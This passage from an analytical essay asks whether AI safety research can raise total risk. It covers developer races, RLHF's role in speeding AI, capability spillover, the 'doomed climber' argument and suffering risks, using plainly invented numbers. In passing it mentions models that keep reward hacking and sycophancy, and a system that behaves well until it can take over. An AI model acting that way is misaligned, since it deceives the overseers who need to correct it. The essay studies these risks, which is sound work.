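3. A reckless developer is more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without strong laws, cautious developers adopt more of the safeguards that researchers recommend.

If all four are true, each new safeguard adds to the reckless developers' early lead, which also grows by itself. That would be a reason to do more work on policy, because a rule that binds everyone doesn't put the developers who would have complied anyway at a disadvantage.

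Even if the premises hold, research that shifts the lead to reckless developers may still lower total risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one cautious and one reckless developer are equally likely to build the decisive system first. The chance that the system causes a catastrophe is 2% if the cautious developer builds it and 10% if the reckless one does, so total risk is 6%. A new safeguard then halves the cautious developer's risk to 1% but slows it down. If its chance of building the system first falls to 40%, total risk rises to 6.4%. If that chance falls only to 45%, total risk drops to 5.95%. The break-even point is about 44%. If a law made both developers use the safeguard, and this halved each one's risk and left their chances of being first equal, total risk would be 3%.

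The third premise seems safe to assume, at least for developers of similar ability. The first is plausible but doesn't guarantee a growing lead, because followers can copy published methods and hire the leader's staff. According to the argument itself, the leading companies have had similar capabilities despite large differences in how they treat safety.

Whether the second and fourth premises hold depends on the kind of research. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes developers who will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. Research that adds a round of tests uses up some of that amount, while research that makes an existing test faster lets a cautious developer be as safe as before and lose less time. If a safety method also makes the product better, reckless developers will adopt it too. This argument requires a finding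 to slow down whoever adopts it, and the worry about faster deployment requires it to speed them up, so the two can't both apply in full to the same finding.

Safety findings could also delay a system's release or prevent it. For example, a company might shelve a new model if internal tests show that it can't be relied on to do only what it has permission to do.

If a developer shelved a release because of safety findings, that would fit the argument that cautious developers lose time. The overall effect would then depend on whether its competitors have the same problem, look for it and hold back too. Shelving a release is also a smaller step than stopping development, since the company can keep training models and using them internally.

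Shelving the model would also make risk compensation more relevant. A developer that holds back a finished model for safety reasons shows the restraint that the commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* had found missing. Research that kept the model within its permitted scope would probably lead to the release of that model or something like it. This would be good if the research provided a reliable fix. If the fix worked only in the tests, the company would lose its reason for caution while users faced much the same danger. The tests that found the problem therefore discourage deployment, while a method presented as a solution encourages it, though both count as safety research.

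Outside AI, many researchers have sometimes abandoned a line of work together after finding that it might be dangerous. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) describes work towards mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of normal molecules. Immune systems might fail to recognise these bacteria. Many of the scientists who had pursued parts of this work published a warning in *Science* and publicly gave it up. Because they stopped together, they had less reason to fear that colleagues would overtake them. They also had much less money at stake than AI companies do.

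### The case of human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the main historical case of safety research that may have sped up AI development. People compare a model's answers, and these comparisons are used to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how much people will like an answer. Developers then adjust the first model so that its answers score higher. The simpler alternative is supervised training, or imitation, in which the model learns to copy good answers that people have written or selected.

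Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 to make AI safer. He defends that decision in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023). He had expected RLHF to fail eventually, since people can't reliably judge the actions of systems that understand more than they do. But he thought this problem would be hard to work on before researchers had tried the basic solution. Many of the more ambitious methods also train AI systems on expensive human judgements. One example is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge.

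One objection to RLHF is that it made AI more profitable and so hastened dangerous systems. Christiano replies that imitation works nearly as well and that companies would have adopted RLHF sooner or later. He guesses that all his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He also thinks that making AI less useful is a poor way to buy time, because people would underestimate what the models could do and progress would be more abrupt once they found out.

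Another objection is that RLHF hides problems by making models look well behaved. Christiano thinks that without RLHF, developers would have covered up the same problems with cruder fixes instead of looking for deeper solutions. He doesn't claim that further work on RLHF is automatically good, and he concedes that the case against it would be strong if the whole approach of training on human judgements were a dead end, because most of the benefits would then disappear.

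A commenter on Christiano's essay attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF and guessed that ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano at first found this implausible, but the commenter turned out to be counting all AI investment, which they put at $200–500 billion for 2023. Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have added 2–5% to a total of that size. Overall, he estimated that AGI would arrive one to four weeks later if ChatGPT had not been released. The commenter thought the effect was larger, because more of this money would go directly towards AGI and because ChatGPT might have started a race between Google and Microsoft.

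These weeks are the effect of ChatGPT as a whole, and only part of it is due to RLHF. Christiano gave more weight to ChatGPT being free, easy to use and built for conversation. Participants compared two OpenAI models, one trained on the answers that people had rated highest and a later one trained with RLHF, but disagreed about how much better the later one was. The later model may also have had different training data, so the comparison couldn't isolate the effect of RLHF. The commenter later cited Microsoft's Sydney chatbot as proof that the alternative to RLHF didn't produce a product anyone could sell, but was relying on another person's guess that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF.

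Another participant argued that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers who developed it achieved nothing, and if companies wouldn't have, the researchers are responsible for the acceleration. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters even if it would have happened eventually, and that a harmful effect still has to be weighed against the good ones. He is right, but this reasoning applies to the harms as well as the benefits, so a defender of RLHF can't count all of its safety benefits and then dismiss the acceleration as inevitable.

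Comparing the harm from faster AI development with the benefit of safety research requires converting time into risk. Suppose, hypothetically, that each extra year of preparation before AGI would lower the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points. Bringing AGI forward by four weeks would then add about 0.15 points. RLHF research that caused this acceleration would still have reduced risk overall if it had lowered risk by more than 0.15 points in other ways, for example by giving researchers a few more years to study how the method fails. An acceleration of a year would require a benefit of more than 2 points, which is much less plausible.

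Time may also matter less than which AI systems researchers can study. Christiano expects most useful safety work to happen when researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous. If so, a month at that stage is worth more than a month earlier, and faster progress in 2023 did little harm. But if safety depends on laws and institutions that take decades to build, the earlier months matter too.

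Nielsen takes the second view. He argues that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at almost everything, would be dangerous mainly because of the power it gives, whether people or the AI itself uses it. Such an AI might discover a cheap way to kill most of humanity, and then even perfect control over one company's system would not stop other people from building a less restrained one. He thinks alignment work reduces some risks but also brings that power sooner, by making AI acceptable to customers, governments and the media. His main example is RLHF. He believes that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he says he desperately hopes he is wrong.

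Nielsen proposes strengthening institutions and defences outside the AI companies instead. This is a reasonable priority if he is right about where the danger lies. But to show that alignment research has been net-negative, he would also need to estimate how much it sped up AI development, and he doesn't. Christiano's guess of a few days covers only his own work on RLHF and early language models. If alignment research as a whole brought AGI forward by no more than a few weeks, even a slight reduction in the risk of losing control would make up for it. Nielsen's case is stronger if RLHF helped to set off a lasting race, because the effect of a race could grow beyond a few weeks.

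Later evidence supports part of each position. In 2026, Chen and colleagues set AI agents to reduce failures that included sycophancy and reward hacking, so training had not removed these problems almost a decade after the first RLHF project. Christiano had expected this, and researchers can now study the failures in real systems, as he had hoped. But commercial AI grew enormously before these problems were solved, as Nielsen and other critics had feared. Nobody can observe how quickly AI would have grown if RLHF had arrived a few years later.

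### Measuring capability spillover

Researchers can at least measure whether a safety method makes the model itself more capable. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) proposed that safety researchers report how much a method improves both a measure of safety and standard measures of general ability, which at the time included image classification accuracy and Atari scores. Capability gains from safety work, which they call "capabilities externalities", are not always bad, because a more intelligent model can avoid some mistakes. But because these gains can also do harm, the paper argues that a method more clearly improves safety if it does not change general ability.

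A method's effects on safety and capability have to be compared with how the two usually rise together, since more capable models often score better on safety measures too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that among existing models a 10-point gain in capability usually comes with a 5-point gain on a safety test. One method raises the safety score by 8 points and capability by 10, so it adds only 3 points of safety beyond the usual pattern. Another raises the safety score by 4 points and leaves capability unchanged, so it adds 4. The second method makes models safer for their level of capability, although it raises the safety score by less.

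Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate this with anomaly detection, the task of noticing inputs unlike anything in the training data. Models that classify images more accurately also tend to detect anomalies better, but some methods improve detection without improving accuracy. Truthfulness is harder to separate from capability. A model can give more true answers because it knows more, because its confidence better matches how often it is right, or because it is more honest about what it believes. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend working on the last two. They are also wary of training on user preferences, because users prefer smarter models. By this standard, RLHF inherently mixes safety with capability.

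*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) combined the results of dozens of models on general benchmarks into a capability score for each model, then checked how closely scores on each safety benchmark correlated with it. Many correlated strongly, so a company could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. Those benchmarks still have some value, because some dangers shrink as models improve, but a better score on them is weak evidence that anyone has done something specifically for safety.

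Some recent work builds a capability check into the search for new methods. Chen and colleagues, for example, disqualified methods that clearly lowered a model's general scores, which rules out making a model safer by making it less capable. But a method that raised those scores would pass, so the check does not prevent spillover into capabilities. Reporting the gains would take almost no extra work, since the researchers already had to run the same tests.

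Even a complete set of scores would miss much of the effect that critics of RLHF worry about. They argue that RLHF made models pleasant and predictable enough to sell, and that this brought in money and competitors. A bank could decide to use a model because of a method that had no effect on the model's scores in mathematics. Measuring this effect would require knowing which systems a company released, or released sooner, because the method existed, and usually only the company would know that.

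## When failure is assumed to be certain

If a safety measure only postpones a failure, the system may be more powerful when it fails and do more damage. *AI Safety*, a 2025 paper by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne in *Philosophical Studies*, turns this idea into a general argument. The three philosophers accept that AI threatens human existence and argue that, under certain assumptions, safety measures make the threat worse. They present this as a puzzle, because the reasoning seems sound but the conclusion is highly implausible. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to decide which premise is false.

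### The doomed climber

In their opening example, a rock climber is certain to fall at some point. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but wouldn't stop her from falling. Falling now would break a few bones, but falling from much higher could kill her. Giving her the chalk would therefore be irresponsible, even though chalk is a safety device.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne apply the same reasoning to AI, using four premises:

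1. *Certain Failure:* a safety failure will occur.
2. *Getting Worse:* the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. *Comparison:* we expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails if we provide safety than if we don't.
4. *Common Decency:* if we expect an action to make things go worse, we shouldn't do it.

A failure here means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. The philosophers call this version of the argument non-deterministic because luck can affect how much damage a failure does, though the failure itself is certain. The climber might land on pillows after a long fall or on spikes after a short one, but we can still expect a longer fall to do more damage.

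They exempt many ordinary precautions from the argument, such as sterilising surgical instruments, labelling medicines and locking the front door, because these don't obviously make anything more dangerous over time. Locking doors, for example, doesn't make burglars more powerful. They also exempt maintenance checklists for aeroplanes. Checklists may have contributed to larger planes and so to deadlier crashes, but they think the benefits of air travel clearly outweigh that harm. So a measure can be worth having even if it makes the next accident worse. They leave open whether the argument applies to nuclear safety.

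In an online discussion of the paper by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, one reader asked, "Isn't this just assuming the conclusion?" This isn't an objection by itself, because the premises of any valid argument guarantee its conclusion. But this argument is so short that its strength depends almost entirely on whether its premises are true.

### If failure is likely but not certain

The argument compares the outcomes with and without a safety measure, which is the right comparison for a claim of net harm. But it fixes the chance of failure at 100% in both cases, which leaves out the main purpose of most safety measures: making failure less likely.

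Suppose, with invented numbers, that failure is certain without a safety measure and does 10 units of harm. With the measure, the system is more powerful when it fails, so failure does 15 units. If failure is still certain, the measure adds 5 units of harm. But if the measure cuts the chance of failure to 50%, the expected harm is 7.5 units. The measure reduces expected harm if it brings the chance of failure below two thirds, because 15 × 2/3 = 10.

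More generally, let p be the chance of failure without the measure and D the harm a failure would do, with p' and D' for the values with the measure. Leaving all other effects aside, the measure reduces expected harm if

*p'/p < D/D'.*

The table shows how low the measure must bring the chance of failure if failure is certain without it and does 10 units of harm.

| Harm if the system fails with the measure | The measure helps if the chance of failure is below |
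|---|---|
| 15 | 67% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1% |

Dropping the assumption of certain failure therefore doesn't refute the argument. If damage grows steeply with power, even a measure that prevents most failures can do harm. To defend their conclusion without assuming certain failure, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne would have to show that safety measures can't make failure unlikely enough to offset the extra damage. Their reply to optimists partly supports this claim.

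### Can safety keep up with power?

Safety measures that make disasters rarer can reduce the total harm even if each disaster is worse. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne don't accept rarer disasters as an answer to their argument, because a longer wait for the next disaster will make it worse. But suppose that without safety measures AI would cause ten disasters in a century, each doing 10 units of harm, and that with them it would cause two, each doing 40. The total would fall from 100 to 80.

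They take more seriously the view that safety could improve faster than danger grows. If there is no limit to how much harm AI can eventually do, safety has to become almost perfect, and they doubt that it can.

Part of their reason is what they call bottlenecking. Every safety mechanism depends at some point on fallible things, such as regulators, programmers and the device that cuts the power, and they think there is a hard limit to how reliable these can get. They also describe a perfection barrier, which arises because safety needs a kind of precision that causing damage doesn't. For example, hitting a bullseye that covers 10% of a dartboard can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board, and hitting the middle 10% of the bullseye can be more than ten times as hard again.

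Whether these limits make failure certain depends on whether safety stops improving. Suppose the chance of a failure can never go below 1% a year. The chance of avoiding failure is then at most 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, over a century and less than 0.01% over a thousand years. But if the chance of failure is 5% in the first decade and halves every decade after that, the chance of never having a failure is about 90%. The dartboard analogy suggests that each improvement will be harder than the last, which is plausible, but we can't use it to predict when improvement will stop.

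An optimist could reply that AI will help make AI safer. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne answer that the same abilities can also do harm, so the balance between safety and danger will fluctuate. They compare this to Superman and Lex Luthor both growing stronger. Even if Superman is usually ahead, Luthor needs to overtake him only once to cause a disaster, and the disaster will be worse the later this happens.

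Danger may never overtake safety, even if safety's lead fluctuates. Suppose that safety starts three steps ahead, and that each year the lead grows or shrinks by one step. If both are equally likely, the lead is certain to disappear eventually. If the lead has a 60% chance of growing each year, the chance that it ever disappears is (0.4/0.6)³, or about 30%. Fluctuation therefore makes failure certain when the two sides are evenly matched, but not when safety tends to pull ahead. Deciding which case is closer to the truth returns us to the original question of whether safety can keep up.

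### Ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories*, a related paper by Cappelen, Hawthorne and Simon Goldstein, doesn't treat the destruction of humanity as certain. It describes four ways humanity could survive the next few thousand years. Scientific barriers may prevent extremely powerful AI, or humanity may ban the research that leads to it. If people do build it, its goals may give it no reason to destroy us, or we may be able to detect and disable any system with goals that would lead it to do so.

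AI destroys humanity only if all four fail, so the probability of destruction is the product of each one's chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each chance were 70%, an invented figure, the probability of destruction would be 0.7⁴, or about 24%. "Destruction" is used loosely here to include a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years and people losing the ability to control their own lives.

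This is compatible with the Certain Failure premise, because humanity could survive and still suffer an accident that kills 10,000 people. But if only the smaller disaster is certain, a safety measure could still reduce the chance of the larger one.

In their replies to critics, Cappelen and colleagues say that their doubts about alignment don't prove that it will fail. They also accept Leonard Dung's suggestion that aligned AI systems might keep misaligned ones in check, which gives humanity another way to survive. Dung points out that there may be other ways to survive that nobody has thought of, so their method gives only an upper limit on the risk. Cappelen and colleagues agree in principle, but doubt that the method overestimates the risk by much.

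Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, describes the method as assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity, then asking how humanity might be saved. She considers this a good way to organise the possibilities. But starting a calculation from an assumption is not evidence that the assumption is true. This calculation replaces the assumption with a probability, whereas the climbing argument keeps certain failure as a premise throughout.

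Other critics doubt that destruction is likely. Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, argues that Cappelen and colleagues haven't shown that conflict between humans and powerful AI would destroy humanity. Countries also favour some people over others and come into conflict, but this alone gives us little reason to expect them to wipe everyone out. Svarc also objects, much as Sharadin does, that wanting some power is different from wanting as much as possible. To show that AI would destroy humanity for power, one would have to show that destroying humanity was, all things considered, the best way to achieve a wide range of goals.

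Cappelen and colleagues reply that countries deter each other because they are comparably strong, whereas humans may be unable to deter a vastly more powerful AI. They add that over thousands of years even countries might cause a catastrophe on the scale of extinction. The point about deterrence is a good reason to take the danger more seriously than the comparison with countries suggests, but it doesn't make destruction certain, and they don't claim that it does.

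### Limiting the damage

Some people accept that AI will fail but reject the Getting Worse premise, so they try to limit the harm. *AI Safety* calls this approach mitigation. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne do not object to ordinary mitigation. If an AI system is going to infect someone with a dangerous virus tomorrow, we should develop an antiviral drug. But they doubt that mitigation can do much against the worst disasters, because it depends on the same fallible people and devices. They also think undoing damage is harder than preventing it, just as cancelling a ripple in a pond is much harder than making one.

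They add that mitigation could make things worse by changing when failures happen. If it postpones a failure, the system will be more powerful when it fails. Even if it leaves the average date unchanged, it could raise the expected damage by spreading the possible dates further apart. For example, if the damage equals the square of the number of years until the failure, a failure that is certain to come in year 10 does 100 units of damage. If the failure is equally likely to come in year 5 or year 15, the expected damage is (25 + 225)/2 = 125.

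This reasoning requires damage to keep growing at an increasing rate. If damage can't exceed 100 units, perhaps because everyone is dead by then, spreading out the dates reduces the expected damage to (25 + 100)/2 = 62.5. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne admit that a maximum level of damage would limit their argument. Once a fall from the climber's current height would kill her, climbing higher can't make the fall worse. They think AI may be different because it might do worse things than kill everyone. But if AI can't, someone who believes the next failure will kill everyone can't use this argument to oppose a safety measure.

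The timing argument also leaves out that mitigation reduces the damage a system of a given power can do. Suppose that damage is proportional to power, and that containment halves the damage at every level of power but delays failure until the system is one and a half times as powerful. A failure that would have done 10 units of damage then does 7.5. Containment would make the failure worse only if it delayed failure until the system was more than twice as powerful.

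Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne accept that attaching handles to the rock face could be a great idea. The climber will probably get higher, but she can also grab a handle as she falls, so her expected injury is smaller even though she falls from higher up. The effect of a particular kind of safety research therefore depends largely on whether it is more like chalk or more like handles. They suggest that many existing techniques combine prevention with mitigation, and leave it to later work to relate their categories to actual research.

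### Looking beyond the first failure

Another kind of reply, which *AI Safety* calls holism, is that although safety measures make the first failure worse, we should also count everything that follows. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne imagine a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. You can save the village, but nobody can save the town or the city. If you save the village, the first successful attack kills 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but total deaths fall from 432,000 to 430,000. They agree that you should save the village.

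They say that holists reject the Comparison premise, but that premise holds in the example, because saving the village does make the first attack larger. Getting Worse fails instead, because a worse first disaster doesn't make the world worse overall.

The example also shows that the definition of failure matters. The attack on the village kills fewer than 10,000 people, so it wouldn't count as a failure even if AI caused it. They define the climber's failure as a fall that kills her, which excludes the four-foot fall that breaks a few bones. They say other definitions would work too, but the choice is delicate. A high threshold leaves out many accidents that safety measures might prevent.

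They reply that the case of AI is less straightforward than that of the terrorist. We can't be sure that AI will destroy humanity, since a superintelligent system might ignore us as we mostly ignore ants. A small disaster might also prompt precautions that prevent a larger one. In the example, letting the terrorist destroy the village would save lives overall if it made the attack on the town at least 7 percentage points less likely. If it reduced the likelihood of the attacks on the town and the city equally, half a percentage point would be enough. When later disasters are much bigger than the first, even a small lesson can save many lives. But safety measures can also make later disasters less likely. One that saved the village and made the later attacks half a percentage point less likely would prevent about twice as many deaths as one that only saved the village.

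Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne concede that the net effect of safety measures in such cases is complicated and requires a holistic assessment. If we have to estimate the effects on later disasters, we can't reject a measure just because AI will be more powerful when it first fails. The first failure is decisive only if it matters more than everything after it. Their argument is therefore strongest when people would survive and learn from a failure without the measure, but would not survive a failure with it.

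Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne are less willing to accept that people might learn more from a worse first failure. They argue that if chalk is a bad idea on one climb, it is a bad idea on every climb. But this treats the climbs as unrelated, while people who expect to learn from failure think one climb changes the next. A frightening enough fall might even end climbing for good. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne consider this idea somewhat naive, but admit they have no decisive argument against it.

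Some holists also think that the benefits of AI could outweigh even a final catastrophe. The philosophers answer that every possible benefit has a competing harm, since an AI that could cure cancer could also create a horrific virus. That is a good reason not to assume that the benefits will be greater, but it leaves the balance uncertain, which isn't enough to show that safety measures do net harm.

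### Accidents as warnings

*AI Survival Stories* also argues that preventing accidents could make a ban on dangerous research less likely. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note that the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships. But air pollution kills about seven million people a year and cars kill more than a million, they point out, and the world has banned neither cars nor polluting devices. Small accidents are more likely than large ones but less likely to lead to a ban. Even after a larger accident, people may decide that changing the system would fix the problem.

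Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, find the argument intuitively appealing but doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents much more likely for the sake of an uncertain goal. They also doubt this would work, because a dangerous system might give no warning and behave well until it was strong enough to take over.

Cappelen and colleagues reply that they want to use accidents that happen, not to cause them. This at least partly answers the ethical objection, but it also weakens the case for withholding safety measures. People can prepare to learn from accidents while still trying to prevent them. They can also learn from failures far below the threshold of 10,000 deaths. For example, OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in led Anthropic to check its own tests.

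*AI Safety* also warns that preventing accidents could bring a final catastrophe forward, because AI that seems safe attracts more money and develops faster. This could well happen. But if an earlier catastrophe is worse than a later one, delay has some value, which the climbing argument leaves out. Suppose that a catastrophe is certain eventually, and that safety measures cut its annual chance from 10% to 1%. The average wait then rises from 10 years to 100. Billions of people would live decades longer, which has to be weighed against the greater power of the system that finally fails.

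### Pausing development

A commenter on LessWrong objected that the paper by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne overlooks the central safety measure people argue for, which is to pause or halt AI development. The climbing example fits this proposal very badly, because a pause is like asking the climber to stay where she is or come down, while chalk helps her go up.

The climbing argument's premises apply to a pause only if the pause makes AI more powerful by the time AI first fails. That could happen if only careful developers paused and less careful ones took the lead, but this would need a separate argument. The objection therefore narrows the climbing argument without refuting it. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne themselves list bans on certain AI research and restrictions on hardware among the policies their conclusion might support.

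A pause is a policy, but some technical research could make one easier to enforce. *AI Survival Stories* mentions proposals for monitoring the specialised chips used to train large models, so that governments could restrict how people use the chips. Such work could reduce how powerful AI is when it first fails.

Another commenter on LessWrong accepted the argument and worried that it applied to their own alignment methods, but added that developers seem to be rushing ahead even without any promising methods. If so, withholding safety measures may do little to keep AI weak. In the earlier invented example, a failure did 10 units of harm without the measure and 15 with it. If developers would push ahead anyway, so that a failure without the measure did 14 units of harm, the measure would only have to bring the chance of failure below about 93% to be worth taking.

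## Outcomes worse than extinction and the choice of a scale

Some outcomes could be far worse than human extinction. Research that removes a large risk of extinction can be net-negative if it adds a small risk of one of these outcomes. A scale that counts all catastrophes as equally bad would still rate this research as good, because it makes catastrophe less likely overall.

The outcomes people fear most involve suffering. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) uses the term suffering risk, or s-risk, for a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) mentions futures with trillions of sentient beings spread across space and time. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, such suffering could be a side effect of a large project, result from deliberate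 cruelty, or arise naturally.

### Tomasik's near misses

Brian Tomasik argues in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering that a near miss could lead to astronomical suffering. He contrasts it with a wide miss, such as an AGI that turns the universe into paperclips. That AGI would kill everyone, but it would have no particular reason to create minds. A near-miss AGI is more likely to create the kind of beings humans sympathise with, and it might give them terrible lives.

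In SignFlip, one of Tomasik's two examples, an AGI is instructed to maximise a perfect description of human values. A cosmic ray flips the sign, so the AGI minimises those values instead and fills the galaxies with torment. A more precise description of human values makes the result worse. Error-correcting memory would deal with cosmic rays, but programmers can also get a sign wrong. Tomasik compares this to a typing error in the 2016 US presidential election. A member of Hillary Clinton's campaign staff described a hackers' email as "legitimate" when, by his own account, he had meant to type "illegitimate". The hackers got into the campaign chairman's account, whereas the correct word or complete gibberish would have done no harm.

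In MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AGI to fill the universe with happy creatures. Its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it creates vast numbers of beings with severe mental illness. Each being would suffer much less than in SignFlip, because the AGI isn't trying to cause suffering.

Tomasik calls SignFlip a toy example and MisconfiguredMinds only slightly more realistic. Both examples show that a small error in a goal can have a terrible result, but not how often unfinished alignment research would lead to such an error.

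### A small chance of something much worse

Suppose, with invented numbers, that successful alignment is worth 100, a wide miss 0 and a near miss −1,000. A research programme lowers the probability of a wide miss by ten percentage points, raising the probability of success by nine points and of a near miss by one.

| Outcome | Value | Change in probability | Change in expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
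| Success | 100 | +9 points | +9 |
| Near miss | −1,000 | +1 point | −10 |
| Wide miss | 0 | −10 points | 0 |
| Total | | 0 | −1 |

The research makes a catastrophe nine percentage points less likely, but it is still net-negative. It would break even if a near miss were worth −900. If the research were slightly more accurate, so that 9.5 points went to success and 0.5 to the near miss, the change would be +4.5, whereas with 8 points going to success and 2 to the near miss it would be −12.

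Setting the wide miss at 0 is only a convention, since adding the same number to all three values would not change the comparison. The comparison depends on how far a near miss is below a wide miss, relative to how far success is above a wide miss. Here the first distance is ten times the second, so research has to add more than ten points to the probability of success for every point it adds to the probability of a near miss. The next table shows how this requirement grows.

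| Value of a near miss | Largest share of the moved probability that can go to the near miss without net harm |
|---|---|
| −100 | 50% |
| −1,000 | 9.1% |
| −10,000 | 1% |
| −1,000,000 | 0.01% |

Nobody can forecast the results of research precisely enough to tell whether it meets the last of these standards. So anyone who thinks a near miss could be that bad has to judge the research by probabilities too small to estimate.

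The value of success is uncertain too. An essay from Forethought estimates that the chance of surviving this century is above 80%, but that the future, if people do survive, will on average be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. That average covers everything that might follow survival, not aligned AI in particular. If success were worth 10 instead of 100, the research in the first table would break even only if a near miss were worth −90. Gloor points out in *Suffering-focused AI safety* (2016) that even an aligned system could cause great suffering if its builders wanted to punish an outgroup or didn't care about animal minds.

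### More research can make things worse before it makes them better

Tomasik compares near-miss risk to the Laffer curve, on which tax revenue rises and then falls as the tax rate goes up. Near-miss risk is close to zero with no alignment research, because nobody has pointed the AI towards human values, and zero with perfect research. It peaks somewhere in between, so whether a bit more research raises or lowers the risk depends on which side of the peak we are on.

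His curve covers only near-miss risk. The following invented figures add the chance of success, with the same three values as before.

| Alignment research | Success | Near miss | Wide miss | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| A little | 20% | 5% | 75% | −30 |
| More | 45% | 6% | 49% | −15 |
| A lot | 75% | 3% | 22% | +45 |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 0% | +100 |

Expected value starts to recover before the risk of a near miss peaks. Moving from the second row to the third raises the probability of a near miss by one percentage point and the probability of success by 25, and the added chance of success outweighs the added risk. Expected value in the third row is still lower than it would be with no research. Someone in that situation could therefore regret that the field ever started, yet still have good reason to do more research.

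Nobody knows where we are on such a curve. Tomasik thinks people who worry about near misses can probably do more good by studying how to avoid them than by trying to change the total amount of alignment research.

### Is a near miss really worse than a wide miss?

Tomasik says he has no firm opinion on whether near misses involve more suffering overall. The AGI in MisconfiguredMinds might know enough about human values to avoid creating the worst agony, such as torture, whereas a paperclip maximiser would simulate creatures in agony if that were useful for its work. A near-miss system might also misunderstand what makes a being sentient and create fewer sentient beings than an aligned system would. But outcomes like SignFlip are so bad that even a very low probability of them could make near misses worse on average.

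Gloor describes several ways an uncontrolled AI could cause suffering without valuing it. It might build workers that can suffer, run detailed simulations of evolution to learn about aliens, or fight other AI systems over resources. How much suffering it causes may depend on its goal. A system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible has a reason not to waste resources on anything else. If its goal is only to protect one paperclip, it can use almost everything it controls for simulations and defence, so the more modest goal could lead to more suffering.

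This matters a lot for the first example, because every wide miss the research prevents counts in its favor. If a wide miss is worth −10 instead of 0, the research leaves the expected value unchanged. At −50, it raises the expected value by 4, even though a near miss is still 20 times as bad as a wide miss.

### The dartboard exchange

In *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks more than it increases them?* (Effective Altruism Forum, 2021), Michael St. Jules asked how people weigh these effects. Safety work that prevents suffering usually also prevents extinction. But if an AI with no interest in consciousness killed everyone, the future might contain little suffering, so preventing extinction could increase s-risks.

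Steven Byrnes, who declared a conflict of interest, answered with a picture of a dartboard. The bullseye is worth a lot of points because hardly anyone wants astronomical suffering. Other parts of the board have large negative scores, and a dart that misses the board scores zero. If AI developers would otherwise miss the board, helping them aim could do harm. But Byrnes thinks they will hit it anyway, because everyone wants AI to do what they intend and the obvious methods are good enough to give it goals vaguely like the intended ones. Safety research then moves the dart from the rest of the board towards the bullseye.

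If Byrnes is right, the first example takes probability away from the wrong outcome. Moving ten percentage points from a near miss to success is worth 0.1 × 1,100 = +110. But he limited his claim to the type of AGI he works on and considers most likely. He acknowledged that researchers who expect other designs may think an AGI could end up with more or less random goals, such as wanting its field of view to be all white, even after a reasonable effort to prevent this.

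St. Jules doubted both steps. He saw a continuum between random goals and the intended ones, with no clear point where better aim stops being dangerous. Even among systems that hit the board, a more accurate one might care more about sentience, and so create more beings who could suffer or come into conflict with others. The worst scores may therefore be right next to the bullseye. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the outer part of the board is worth −20 and a ring around the bullseye is worth −1,000. If research moves ten percentage points of probability out of the outer part, eight to the bullseye and two to the ring, the expected value falls by 10. Byrnes's conclusion therefore depends both on hitting the board by default and on most of the improvement getting past any such ring.

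Byrnes replied that safety research includes more than trying to give an AGI the full range of human values. It also asks whether anyone should try, and may conclude that this is too dangerous. He compared the field to a team that spends an hour studying the rules of a new board game. That team should do better than one that spends the hour watching television, even if some of its plans turn out badly. St. Jules answered that these kinds of work are hard to separate, because research on how machines can learn human values may help people build risky systems whatever the field concludes. People who read the published work may also have different priorities from the researchers.

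By the end, they mainly disagreed about how much technical safety work is bad on some plausible views. Byrnes thought most of it was good on some of these views and harmless on all of them, while St. Jules thought almost all of it was good on some and bad on others. Neither checked this against a list of projects, though Byrnes recommended asking about the possible harms of each one. The exchange gives no estimate of how much safety research increases s-risks, but it shows that an estimate would require knowing where AI would end up without the research and which outcomes lie between that point and success.

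### Keeping away from the worst designs

During the exchange, Daniel Kokotajlo pointed St. Jules to Yudkowsky's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, a proposal on the alignment wiki Arbital. Yudkowsky defines a hyperexistential risk as an AGI whose outcome is worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He proposes that designers keep an AGI's design far from any design that would have such an outcome.

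An AGI that contains an exact description V of what humans value is one small error away from an AGI that maximises −V. V also identifies the worst possible outcome, which anyone who wants to extort something from the AGI could use as the most effective threat.

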